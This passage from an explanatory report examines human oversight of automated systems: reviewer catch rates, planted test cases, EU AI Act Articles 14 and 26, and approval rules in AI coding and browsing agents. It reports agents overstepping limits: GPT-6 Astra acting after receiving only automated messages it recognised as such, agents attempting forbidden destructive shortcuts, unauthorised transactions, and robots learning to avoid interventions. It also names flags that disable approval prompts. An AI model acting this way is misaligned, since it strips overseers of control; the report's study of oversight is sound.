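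Requiring human review can also shift blame onto the reviewers. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a false facial recognition match, both the companies behind the technology and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green argues that the people who chose to deploy such a system bear more responsibility for its errors than the official who failed to catch one.

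This is strong evidence against assuming that review works, but it doesn't show that review always fails. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where child welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An opinion article in The Parliament Magazine adds that operators have rescued self-driving cars from danger and that millions of people have spotted false statements by chatbots. It is hard to know what share of errors people catch, because they can't count the ones they miss. Many of Green's examples also concern predictions about people, where the right answer may not emerge for years, if ever. A driver who is watching the road and can see that the car is about to hit something has an easier judgement to make.

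### What a review is worth

In the earlier example, asking a person cost 10 and the harm cost 1,000,000. If the person catches only a fraction *c* of harmful actions, and *p* is the probability that an action is harmful, then

value of a review = c · p · 1,000,000

The figures below are invented for illustration, but the two catch rates are close to those in the airport game.

| Probability of harm | Value at a catch rate of 0.9 | Value at a catch rate of 0.3 |
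|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 90 | 30 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 9 | 3 |

At a cost of 10, reviewing the riskier actions is worthwhile and reviewing the safer ones loses money, whether the reviewer is alert or inattentive.

Suppose a reviewer's system takes 100 of the riskier actions and 900 of the safer ones each day. If the reviewer checks only the riskier ones and has a catch rate of 0.9, the net benefit is 100 × (90 − 10), or 8,000. A rule that requires review of every action adds 900 checks that each lose 1, which reduces the net benefit to 7,100. A cautious regulator might accept this modest loss for the sake of thoroughness.

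But ten times as many checks, nearly all of them uneventful, may also exhaust the reviewer. If the catch rate falls to 0.3, reviewing the riskier actions gains 100 × (30 − 10), or 2,000, a day, while reviewing the safer ones loses 900 × (10 − 3), or 6,300, for a net loss of 4,300. Reviewing everything at 0.3 also prevents less expected harm (5,700 a day) than reviewing only the riskier actions at 0.9 (9,000 a day).

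The selective rule leaves the 900 safer actions unchecked, with an expected harm of 9,000 a day. Human review is too expensive a way to reduce that harm, but an automatic safeguard costing less than 10 per action might be worthwhile, as Volvo's emergency braking would have been in Tempe.

### What improves the catch rate

Psychologists have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) list several disappointing attempts and then test planted targets. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* tested financial rewards, and *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies and only one worked.

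| Remedy | Effect on missed rare targets |
|---|---|
| Showing people which parts of the image they have not yet looked at | None |
| Showing half of the image at a time | None |
| Making people wait before they answer | The problem persisted |
| Filming people while they search | Better detection overall, but rare targets still suffered as much |
| Adding a second searcher | Helped in one study, not in another |
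| Paying more for finding rare targets | Faster and more accurate detection of them |
| A burst of frequent targets, with feedback | Fewer misses, but more false alarms in Wolfe and colleagues' study |
| Planted targets spread through the task, with feedback | Fewer misses and no increase in false alarms |

Some of the best evidence is for **planted cases**. In Becker and colleagues' first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. A T was present in 10% of 250 real trials. For half of the students, the researchers scattered 50 extra trials among these, all containing a T, and told the students afterwards where the T was. The other half got 50 extra trials in one block, with a T in half of them. Both groups found more of the real targets than they did without the extra trials. Later experiments suggest that the benefit comes from making targets seem more common, and that it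 depends on the planted targets resembling the real ones.

Airport screening software already projects fictitious guns and explosives into images of real luggage, and officers whose scores fall too low have to retrain. The operator of an AI system could similarly plant proposals that a reviewer should refuse. This would also let the operator measure the catch rate, which is almost impossible with real errors if only one action in 10,000 is harmful. If planted cases made up 1% of what the reviewer saw, they would add about 0.1 to the cost of each real review in the illustration. Raising the catch rate from 0.3 to 0.9 would add 60 to the value of each review of a riskier action, so even a much smaller improvement would justify that cost.

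This method is limited because planted errors have to resemble real ones. Operators can plant the kinds of error they already know about, such as a payment to the wrong account, but not a failure that nobody has thought of. Reviewers who get better at finding the planted kinds may not get better at finding others.

**A second reviewer** helps most when the first is poor. If each catches 30% of harmful actions and their mistakes are independent, together they catch 1 − 0.7², or 51%. For a riskier action, the net benefit rises from 20 to 31. If each catches 90%, together they catch 99%, but the net benefit falls from 80 to 79 because the extra catches don't justify the second review. Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, since the same misleading suggestion can fool both people and each may rely on the other to be careful. This may be why the laboratory results conflict. *Comparing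 Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did not improve sensitivity over having two screeners, so planting is not an obvious replacement for a second screener.

**Deciding before seeing the machine's answer** is a more direct remedy for automation bias. Green cites experiments in which people used an algorithm better when they had to make a preliminary decision first. This suits a radiologist who can read the image without the algorithm. It is harder to apply to an AI agent that proposes one step in a long task, because having the reviewer work out the step first removes much of the reason for using the agent.

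A reviewer can't stop an action without **time to decide and authority to refuse**, but these seem to achieve little by themselves. The Tempe operator got an alert only a fifth of a second before the impact. However, forcing people to answer more slowly did not cure the low-prevalence effect, and judges and recruiters with full authority to disagree often used it badly. Gaudeul and colleagues' participants wanted guidance on when to override, which neither time nor authority provides. Green also mentions written justification and a supervisor's approval for each override as measures already in use that researchers still need to evaluate.

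Both the illustration and the research on rare targets support **fewer and better-chosen reviews**. If a trigger selects actions that are more likely to be harmful, reviewers find errors more often, which should keep their catch rate up. None of the laboratory studies tests this directly with AI agents, whose users approve the great majority of requests. The closest evidence is Hoque and colleagues' small experiment, in which people supervising three robots got more done when the robots asked for help only in new or risky states. However, reviewers never see the errors that the trigger fails to flag.

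Other proposals focus on the organisation rather than the individual reviewer. Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is appropriate, provide evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. Under this proposal, an agency should not use an algorithm that is unacceptable without a reviewer unless there is evidence that the reviewer helps. Walter (2023) similarly argues, in relation to the EU's AI rules, that organisations should rely on human overseers only where they have proved effective for the case at hand. Neither proposal has been tested in the kind of trial used for planted targets.

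After the Tempe crash, Uber combined several of these ideas. It put a second person back in the car, installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor each time. It limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, down from ten. It also stopped suppressing emergency braking and kept Volvo's system switched on. The NTSB judged that the second operator and the attention monitoring began to address the failures in oversight. Because Uber changed so much at once, and also cut its top test speed from 45 to 25 miles per hour, its later record could not show which measure helped.

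### Charging for attention

Assigning a cost to human review can ration reviewers' attention if that cost includes fatigue as well as wages. In the illustration, adding 900 routine reviews reduced the value of each of the 100 important ones by 60, for a total loss of 6,000. That loss adds about 6.7 to the cost of each routine review, raising it from 10 to about 16.7.

Suppose an action has a one in 70,000 chance of causing the harm, and an alert reviewer's check is worth about 12.9. A planner that counts only wages would request the check, while one that also counts fatigue would save the reviewer's attention for a more dangerous action. The penalty for fatigue should change during the day, since one more request does little damage at the start of a shift but may do a lot after several hundred. It should also be based on measured catch rates, because a planner that measures only response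 time would set the penalty too low for a tired reviewer who approves everything quickly.

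## What do Article 14 of the EU AI Act and other laws require?

If a rule only requires approval, a reviewer who is too tired to check anything can satisfy it by approving every request. The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, partly addresses this problem. Article 14 requires companies to build AI systems that people can oversee effectively, and it mentions automation bias by name. But it sets no minimum catch rate, and for most systems it doesn't list decisions that a person must approve.

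Article 14 covers only high-risk AI systems. Some of these are products that EU safety law already regulates, or safety components of such products, such as software in a medical device. The rest are used in sensitive areas listed in Annex III of the Act, including hiring, education and credit scoring. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

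The self-driving car behind the parked truck is not directly subject to Article 14. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that only a few articles apply to AI in certain products, including vehicles and aircraft. The laws on those products are due to include equivalent requirements eventually, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

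Software for shortlisting job applicants is a better test case. Suppose it accepts or rejects most applicants by itself and passes the others to a recruiter. The company that sells the software is the provider, and the employer that uses it is the deployer.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the consolidated text as of 27 July 2026, which has five paragraphs.

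Paragraph 1 requires the provider to design the system, including its interface, so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. Shortlisting software that showed the recruiter only the names of successful applicants would probably not meet this requirement, because the recruiter could not discover a wrongful rejection.

Under paragraph 2, the purpose of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. It applies particularly to risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy. Oversight is therefore meant to add to other safeguards. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber switched off automatic braking and relied on the operator instead.

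Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures to be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. "Level of autonomy" has no technical definition here and loosely means how independently the system works. The provider can build measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. In the shortlisting example, the software might delay each rejection by a day so that a recruiter can reverse it. Or the provider might instruct employers to have a recruiter check 100 rejections a week.

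Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate".

| What the overseer must be able to do | What this might mean for the recruiter |
|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limitations, and monitor it for anomalies | Knowing that the software handles foreign qualifications badly, and being able to see whether it is rejecting more people who have them |
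| Remain aware of automation bias | Knowing that people tend to accept a low score without checking it |
| Interpret the output correctly | Knowing whether a score of 70 is a probability or a ranking |
| Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Being able to shortlist somebody the software rejected |
| Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | Being able to halt the screening without rejection letters continuing to go out |

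The provider has to make these abilities possible, but the paragraph does not require the software to get approval before it rejects an applicant, or the recruiter to look at every rejection. Most of Article 14 therefore regulates how the system is designed. The stop function is its most concrete part. Cutting the power would not be enough if the system then stopped somewhere dangerous, so the designer needs to include a safe fallback state.

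Paragraph 5 is different because it requires people to approve individual decisions. It applies to remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on a street camera with a database. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. This is a required minimum of human oversight because it applies however high the software's confidence score is.

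The word "separately" matters because a second reviewer who simply agrees with the first adds no protection.

EU or national law can waive the two-person requirement as disproportionate in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The Detroit arrest and the London facial recognition matches that Green described both involved the police, so the exception can apply to the kind of case where human review has already gone wrong.

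### What the deployer must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the duties of deployers. An employer using the shortlisting software would have to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It would also have to tell applicants and its own workers' representatives about the system where the rules require it, and keep the automatic logs it controls for at least six months.

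The deployer also has to monitor the system. If it has reason to believe that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must tell the provider and the authorities without undue delay and suspend its use. This duty to suspend use adds to Article 14, which gives the overseer the ability to stop the system. Banks and other financial institutions can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules in financial services law.

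Article 26 also contains a stricter rule for police who search recorded footage for a particular suspect. They need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority, beforehand or within 48 hours, unless they are making an initial identification from objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop the search at once and delete the associated personal data. They also may not base any decision with adverse legal effects solely on the software's output, even where national law has lifted the two-person check.

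For everyone else, Article 26 largely leaves deployers to decide how to organise oversight. It sets no maximum workload and no minimum time per case. A deployer could therefore train its staff fully and give them full authority to object, but assign them so many cases that they catch far fewer errors. A regulator might argue that "necessary support" includes enough time to do the job, but this isn't explicit in the text.

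### Can a system that minimises human help comply?

The rules for high-risk systems do not apply yet, so no court has ruled on whether either design complies with them. The analysis below is an interpretation of the text.

Suppose the shortlisting software assigns a cost of 2 to each referral to the recruiter and 200 to each wrongful rejection that a referral would prevent. It then refers an applicant when the estimated chance of a wrongful rejection is above 1%. Nothing in Article 14 forbids this calculation, which resembles paragraph 3 in adjusting human involvement to risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and the software multiplies these two quantities to decide which applicants to refer.

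The resemblance is limited. Paragraph 3 mentions risk, autonomy and context, but not the value of the overseer's time. That value could be considered only under general phrases such as "appropriate and proportionate", which leave its weight open to argument. The figure of 200 would also be hard to defend if the wrongful rejections were discriminatory. As Laux and Ruschemeier point out, product safety law assumes that people can measure harm and set an acceptable level of risk, whereas protecting fundamental rights depends on judging whether an interference is proportionate. The Act combines the two approaches without settling how they fit together.

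The most plausible reading is that a planner may decide which cases to bring to a person's attention, provided that the person's abilities under paragraph 4 don't depend on its decisions. Several things would then have to stay outside the optimisation:

- **The power to override.** The recruiter must be able to reverse the output "in any particular situation", including rejections that the planner considered too safe to refer. The unsupervised level in the first competence-aware system, in which nobody could override an action, would be hard to reconcile with this.
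- **The stop function.** The planner must have no way to delay or block a stop, whatever it expects the interruption to cost. A training penalty for interventions needs particular care, since robots have learned to avoid interventions without learning the task.
- **Some of the information for monitoring.** If the recruiter sees only the cases that the planner refers, its confident mistakes stay hidden.
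- **The two-person check on biometric matches.** No saving in time can justify skipping it where it applies.

A random sample chosen by a separate program would help with monitoring. Suppose the software rejects 9,000 people without referring them and is wrong about 1% of them. A random sample of 300 rejections would contain three mistakes on average and would have about a 95% chance of containing at least one. The recruiter would still have to recognise the mistake.

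The provider has to assess a planner before selling it, even if the planner will keep learning afterwards. Under the Act, a later change is a "substantial modification" if it changes the intended purpose assessed, or if the provider did not plan for it in the initial assessment and it affects compliance with the requirements. A provider could therefore describe in advance how far the software may reduce referrals as it gains experience. Loosening its limits beyond that range could be a substantial modification. A recruiter who consents to the change cannot waive the provider's duties.

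A design that requires human approval doesn't automatically comply either. Software that waited for a recruiter to approve every rejection could still fail if the recruiter had no usable explanation of the score or no authority to disagree with it. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, authorities should judge oversight by its effectiveness. On that view, a provider has to consider whether the approvals are meaningful, as well as whether the software collects them.

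### When the rules apply, and to which systems

Articles 14 and 26 were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force six days earlier and postponed them. The Official Journal of the European Union gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, such as the shortlisting software, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The stated reasons for the delay are that technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and that applying the rules anyway would have raised costs too much.

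Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists the amendments to the Act, and none changes the wording of Article 14 or Article 26. Other changes may reduce Article 14's effect on some products. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where product laws that offer equal or better protection may apply instead of the Act's requirements. Article 14 also no longer applies directly to machinery, just as it does not to vehicles and aircraft. The Commission must add corresponding requirements to machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028, and that law will then set the oversight duties for the makers of many industrial robots.

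The Act will apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly after that date. Under the amending law's introductory notes, a single unit on the market is enough to qualify for this exemption. If the provider lawfully sells one copy of its shortlisting software in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model in 2029 without meeting Article 14, as long as the design stays unchanged. The exemption in the main text covers "operators", a term that includes deployers, so employers who buy the software would also be exempt from Article 26.

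Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design never changes. AI in the EU's own large-scale IT systems must comply by 31 December 2030 if it was in service before 2 August 2027, according to Future of Life Institute's *Article 111*.

Critics raised this problem while the law was still being negotiated. *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, as warning that a hiring system sold before the deadline might stay outside the rules indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and said it gave companies a reason to rush their riskiest systems onto the market, since those carry the most obligations.

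The Act's justification, which Mishcon de Reya's *Article 111* reproduces, is that companies need legal certainty and time to adapt, and that users should be able to keep using systems they already have. This argument is reasonable for a hospital or employer that bought software years ago, but much weaker for a new customer who buys an old model in 2029.

It is also unclear how the exemption would apply to a planner that learns. If the shortlisting software gradually refers fewer applicants, its behaviour may change a great deal while its code stays the same. The provider of a new system can describe such learning in its initial assessment, but an older system may never have been assessed under the Act, so there would be nothing to compare the change with.

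### The draft standard on human oversight

Technical standards are supposed to supply much of the detail that Article 14 leaves out. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has formally recognised for this purpose, is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the Commission requested these standards in May 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, when the others were still in development.

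The one on human oversight is prEN 18229-3, where "prEN" marks a draft European standard. The contents list in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute, divides oversight measures into three categories:

| Category in the draft | Nearest equivalent in the parked-truck example |
|---|---|
| Continuous monitoring | A driver watches the whole manoeuvre |
| Alert-triggered intervention | The car calls the driver when it detects a problem |
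| Retrospective review | Somebody checks the recording afterwards |

None of these headings refers to approval before every action. Alert-triggered intervention is also similar to a planner requesting help only in some states, which suggests that the draft allows selective designs. The value of those designs would depend on what triggers the intervention.

Retrospective review is the loosest of the three. It could work well for the shortlisting software if an employer can reopen an application before filling the job, but it can't reverse a collision. The draft has separate headings for cases where real-time human intervention is technically infeasible and for the time available to react. A system protecting a power grid, for example, might have to disconnect a line faster than anyone could read an alert. An operator asked to approve that action could be blamed for the outcome but would add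 very little protection.

Other headings in the draft deal with problems identified in research on reviewers. They cover overload, conflict and the review of oversight assignments, with separate headings for awareness of automation bias and testing for it. The draft treats disregarding an output, overriding it, reversing it and moving the system to a safe state as separate functions. For biometric identification, the headings include technical measures to prevent unreviewed outputs and ways to keep the reviewers independent. The first seems to mean that the software would withhold a match until the required people had checked it.

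The standard's two headings on automation bias fit on a single page, while biometric identification takes up about two. A short passage can still be strict, but one page is probably too little to tell a provider how to test users as different as recruiters, radiologists and grid operators. According to DIN, the standard is mainly for organisations that place AI systems on the market or put them into service, so employers and hospitals, which control their staff's workload, are not its main audience.

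DIN published the draft on 7 August 2026 and took public comments until 7 October. It is not yet a harmonised standard, so following it brings no presumption of compliance. CEN and CENELEC (2025), the European standards bodies responsible, described an exceptional measure that lets AI standards skip the final vote after a positive public enquiry. Comments from the enquiry can then affect only the next version, so if the measure applies to the oversight standard, even a well-founded objection to the tests for automation bias would not change the first edition.

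The Commission must also issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 14 and 26. These guidelines could help with the question of workload, since they cover both providers and deployers.

### Awareness of a bias is not a cure for it

Laux and Ruschemeier make the most detailed criticism of Article 14. The provider has to enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias, but many of its causes have little to do with awareness. They include tiredness, workload, task difficulty, screen design and whether anyone holds the overseer accountable. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, but most of the rest is up to the deployer, and Article 26, which sets out deployers' duties, doesn't mention automation bias.

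Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will respond to this duty by just adding a warning to the manual. In the European experiment with recruiters and bankers, a warning about biased advice made no measurable difference. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because the Act requires oversight to be effective, providers must take measures that make automation bias less likely. They also think deployers should share the duty, because overseers can't have the "necessary competence" and support if their employer ignores a problem that the Act explicitly names.

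Even on this stricter reading, the duty would be hard to enforce. One wrong decision doesn't prove automation bias, because an independent reviewer might have made the same mistake. An investigator would usually need to examine many decisions or run an experiment that recreated the conditions of the review. Laux and Ruschemeier expect authorities and courts to rely instead on expert witnesses, who could examine records such as when a reviewer opened and approved each case. If a recruiter approved 200 rejections at three-second intervals, the log would be fairly persuasive evidence of automation bias.

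There may also be no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In an example from Langer and colleagues, the provider of a hiring system states that the selection rate for any group should be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. The system selects 30% of women and 40% of men, a ratio of 75%, so the result counts as unfair. But if ten women and ten men applied, the system selected three women and four men, and inviting one more woman would remove the difference. The overseer may reasonably decide that the process was fair, and EU discrimination law doesn't bind them to the provider's threshold. If they accept the list, it is hard to establish whether they were biased towards the machine or correct.

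Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, but not the opposite mistake of rejecting good advice. A provider worried about automation bias could design the screen to cast doubt on every output, which might lead people to make that opposite mistake. Laux and Ruschemeier write that naming only automation bias may reflect a preference for human mistakes over mistakes that shift power to machines. That preference does harm when the person overseeing the system overrides a correct medical warning or rejects a qualified applicant.

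Providers can also exempt a system in an Annex III area from Article 14 by deciding for themselves that it poses no significant risk, for example because it isn't meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment without proper human review. Such a system can still sway the person who reviews its output. If the provider assumes the reviewer will judge independently, the safeguards against automation bias won't apply. Laux and Ruschemeier propose requiring providers to check for this bias before they claim the exemption.

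The best defence of the current wording is that researchers don't agree on what reliably reduces automation bias, so a remedy written into law in 2024 could already look dated by the time the rules apply. Laux and Ruschemeier accept part of this argument. They want the standards to refer to the current state of research, so that the required measures can change with the evidence. Ideally, they think, each oversight arrangement would be tested for bias. But they expect little support for making every provider pay for this, and suggest a list of causes and remedies checked by experts as a cheaper alternative. The heading on tests in prEN 18229-3 is encouraging. Planted cases would be an obvious way to run such tests.

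Oversight could become an "empty shell" when people have to monitor systems they don't fully understand or control, according to another commentary, in Verfassungsblog (2025). Paragraph 4 requires the provider to make it possible for these people to understand the system. But the provider of a complex model may be unable to give an explanation that would let a recruiter spot a bad decision, and a standard on training materials would not change that.

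### The complaint that the Act asks too much

Others think the Act already burdens companies too heavily. In Verfassungsblog's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that postponing the rules leaves their design problems in place. The standards have to cover fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that works in a hospital may be close to meaningless elsewhere. Too few organisations are qualified to assess products under several laws at once. Raposo adds that complicated rules favour companies with plenty of lawyers and money, and may protect fundamental rights less well because authorities apply them inconsistently.

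This argument concerns the Act as a whole and applies only partly to Article 14. Because oversight has to be proportionate, a small provider can comply with fairly simple measures if its system's risks are modest. Deployers are free to organise their own staff. But this flexibility makes it hard to know in advance how much oversight is enough, and that uncertainty is itself a burden. A fixed rule such as the two-person check is more demanding, but a company can tell whether it has complied.

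The Jacques Delors Centre's *The EU's Digital Omnibus is heading in the wrong direction* (March 2026) objected that nobody had comprehensively assessed the effects of the proposed lighter rules, that the estimates of savings were one-sided, and that the changes could weaken safeguards for fundamental rights. For oversight, a one-sided estimate would count the recruiter's hours but not the wrongful rejections those hours prevent.

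The final amendments relaxed one duty related to oversight. Companies must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires the people who oversee high-risk systems to have the necessary competence, so a general awareness course would not be enough for them.

### How other laws divide the responsibility

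Other laws place the human at different points, from the design of a system to a complaint about its decision.

| Law | Who must act | When |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | The provider | Before the system goes on the market |
| AI Act, Article 26 | The deployer | While the system is in use |
| GDPR, Article 22 | The organisation responsible for the decision | When it makes the decision, or afterwards if the person affected asks for human intervention |
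| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The business offering high-impact AI | While it offers the system |
| US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 | Designers, senior officials, commanders and operators | Before development, before fielding and during use |

**Article 22 of the GDPR**, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on consent. Even when an exception applies, the person has safeguards, which can include asking for a human to intervene. Unlike Article 14, which applies to the system, Article 22 applies to a particular decision about a particular person.

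The EU Court of Justice's 2023 judgment on SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made it harder to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by using a nominal human reviewer. SCHUFA scored people's creditworthiness, and banks used the scores when deciding on loans. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank's final decision depends decisively on it. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that this applies even if a bank employee formally has the power to decide otherwise. They conclude that a provider and deployer could meet all the requirements on automation bias in Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still produce an automated decision under the GDPR.

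The judgment's test is what the reviewer's involvement changes in practice, which is closer to a catch rate than anything in Article 14. Loan officers' sign-off counts for little if they refuse nearly everyone with a low score, but it would count for more if they often decided against the score.

The Commission proposed changes to Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025. The proposal would make clear that a company can rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. The 2026 law that postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules did not include this change or any other amendment to the GDPR.

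**South Korea's AI Basic Act** took effect on 22 January 2026. Businesses that offer "high-impact" AI, in fields such as healthcare, hiring and lending, must have people manage and supervise it. Much like the EU Act, the law requires an arrangement for oversight but doesn't require a person to approve each output. The EU's oversight rules for comparable hiring systems won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

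**Directive 3000.09** covers autonomy in weapon systems, unlike the AI Act, which excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes. The directive's January 2023 version requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding, but the directive does not require an operator to approve every target. Certain weapons that defend crewed ships or bases against sudden or overwhelming attacks are exempt from this review if an operator supervises them. The officials' approval resembles the permission that a competence-aware system seeks before using a higher level of autonomy, because one decision covers many later actions that people may not have time to approve individually.

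## How do today's AI agents decide when a person must approve?

Developers of commercial AI agents mostly write their own rules for when a person must approve an action. An agent here is a language model with tools that let it take actions such as editing files, running commands or buying things on a website. The developer sorts actions into those the agent may take freely, those that need a person's approval and those it should refuse.

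The developer can enforce these rules with software outside the model that blocks an action until somebody approves it, or by training or instructing the model to stop and ask. Only the software makes oversight a required minimum in the strict sense, because if the developer relies on the model to ask and it doesn't, nothing else stops the action.

### Permission modes in Claude Code

Claude Code is Anthropic's agent for programmers, and it can run commands on the user's own computer. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, a page of its documentation, lists six modes:

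| Mode | What the agent may do without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Read files |
| Accept edits | Read and edit files, and run common file commands |
| Plan | Read files, and run commands that a second model approves, but make no edits until the user accepts a plan |
| Auto | Everything, subject to checks by a second model |
| Don't ask | Only what the user has approved in advance (the software refuses the rest) |
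| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without checks |

Manual mode resembles the verified autonomy of the car behind the parked truck. A mode covers a whole session, but users can add rules for particular commands. An "allow" rule lets a command through, an "ask" rule forces an approval prompt, and a "deny" rule blocks the command in every mode. Software applies these rules regardless of the model's confidence. A user can also type "don't push" into the conversation, and in auto mode the second model treats this as a reason to block the push. However, Anthropic warns that such an instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long conversation, and recommends a deny rule for a hard guarantee.

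One built-in rule requires a person's approval if Claude tries to delete a critical directory, such as the user's home folder, and no allow rule can approve the command instead. In auto mode, a user at the terminal has two minutes to respond before the software refuses the deletion. By contrast, the Friday meeting assistants acted on their own when their time limit ran out.

This floor has gaps. It detects two deletion commands by their text, so it can miss some uses of them, and it does not cover other commands that can delete the same directories. It still constrains the agent, but users can switch the prompt off in bypass mode with a setting whose name includes the words "even more dangerously skip permissions".

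Other developers' approval prompts work similarly. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) lists the option that disables them in each of four coding agents, such as "--yolo" in Google's Gemini CLI.

With the approval prompts turned off, Dhuri tested a simpler substitute, a page of written rules that the agent reads at the start. Three agents worked on tasks that offered a forbidden shortcut, such as a destructive administrator command. In 90 trials, half with the rules file and half without, a software gate checked requests before they reached the service. The agents attempted something forbidden in three trials without the file and two with it, and the gate blocked every attempt. In 45 trials with no gate and a neutral file, forbidden requests reached the service seven times. Because of a scripting error, Dhuri never tested the rules file without the gate on these tasks, so the results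 don't show how well the file works alone.

### Confirmations that the model learns

OpenAI relies more on training. Its ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, browses websites, fills in forms and makes purchases. According to the *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained it to ask before completing actions that affect the world, such as buying something or sending an email. OpenAI also trained it to refuse some tasks, including gambling and bank transfers.

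Two further safeguards do not depend on the model's judgement in the same way. OpenAI blocks the agent from certain websites, and a "watch mode" pauses it if the user becomes inactive or leaves the conversation while the agent is using something sensitive, such as a bank account. Watch mode cannot ensure that a user who is present is paying attention.

OpenAI tested the learned rules separately:

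| Learned behaviour | Success rate in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|
| Asking before any action that needs confirmation | 91.0% |
| Asking before a financial transaction | 100.0% |
| Asking before changing permissions, for example on a shared document | 100.0% |
| Asking before sending a high-stakes message | 99.9% |
| Refusing gambling and other banned financial tasks | 97.0% |
| Refusing high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89.0% |

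OpenAI says that 91.0% is an underestimate because the test wrongly counted many correct runs as failures. The figure also varies between tests. OpenAI earlier reported 94% for a version of Operator, its previous browsing agent, while the 2025 system card gives Operator 92.1%. None of these rates reflects unnecessary requests, so an agent that asked about everything would score 100%. Even a perfect score on transactions does not make the approval rule a guaranteed minimum, because by the rule of three, 300 purchases without a failure are still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1%.

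For its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI combines training with a written confirmation policy in the agent's instructions. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests in realistic workplace software, with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions. Every task had a safe way to finish. The table shows how often things went wrong with and without the policy.

| Unintended outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol (older model) | GPT-6 Astra |
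|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% → 8.0% | 3.4% → 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% → 7.4% | 6.8% → 4.3% |
| Data sent where it should not go | 14.1% → 8.8% | 4.3% → 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% → 0.0% | 0.0% → 0.0% |

The policy more than halved the older model's overall rate but made little difference to the newer one, which already behaved much better without it. OpenAI designed these tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower. Even with the learned rule, though, the newer model made some unauthorised transactions. Software would have prevented these if it had held every payment until the user confirmed it and the agent had no other way to pay.

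A model can also request approval and then act before a person answers. The UK government's AI Security Institute tested Astra in simulated cybersecurity challenges where it could attack systems outside its assignment. OpenAI reports that Astra tried to get permission for certain actions in 81% of cases, but in 27% it went ahead after receiving only automated messages. In some of these cases, its written reasoning showed that it had recognised the messages as automated.

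### How often people say yes

Software can make an agent wait for approval but cannot ensure that the user reads the request. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported in March 2026 that users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% by August. Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so these rates do not prove that users were careless. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented for whole tasks. They may read plans more carefully, but plans also contain more to disagree with.

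Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid professional testers working on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, which fits the earlier research on rare targets. Anthropic's automated screening blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

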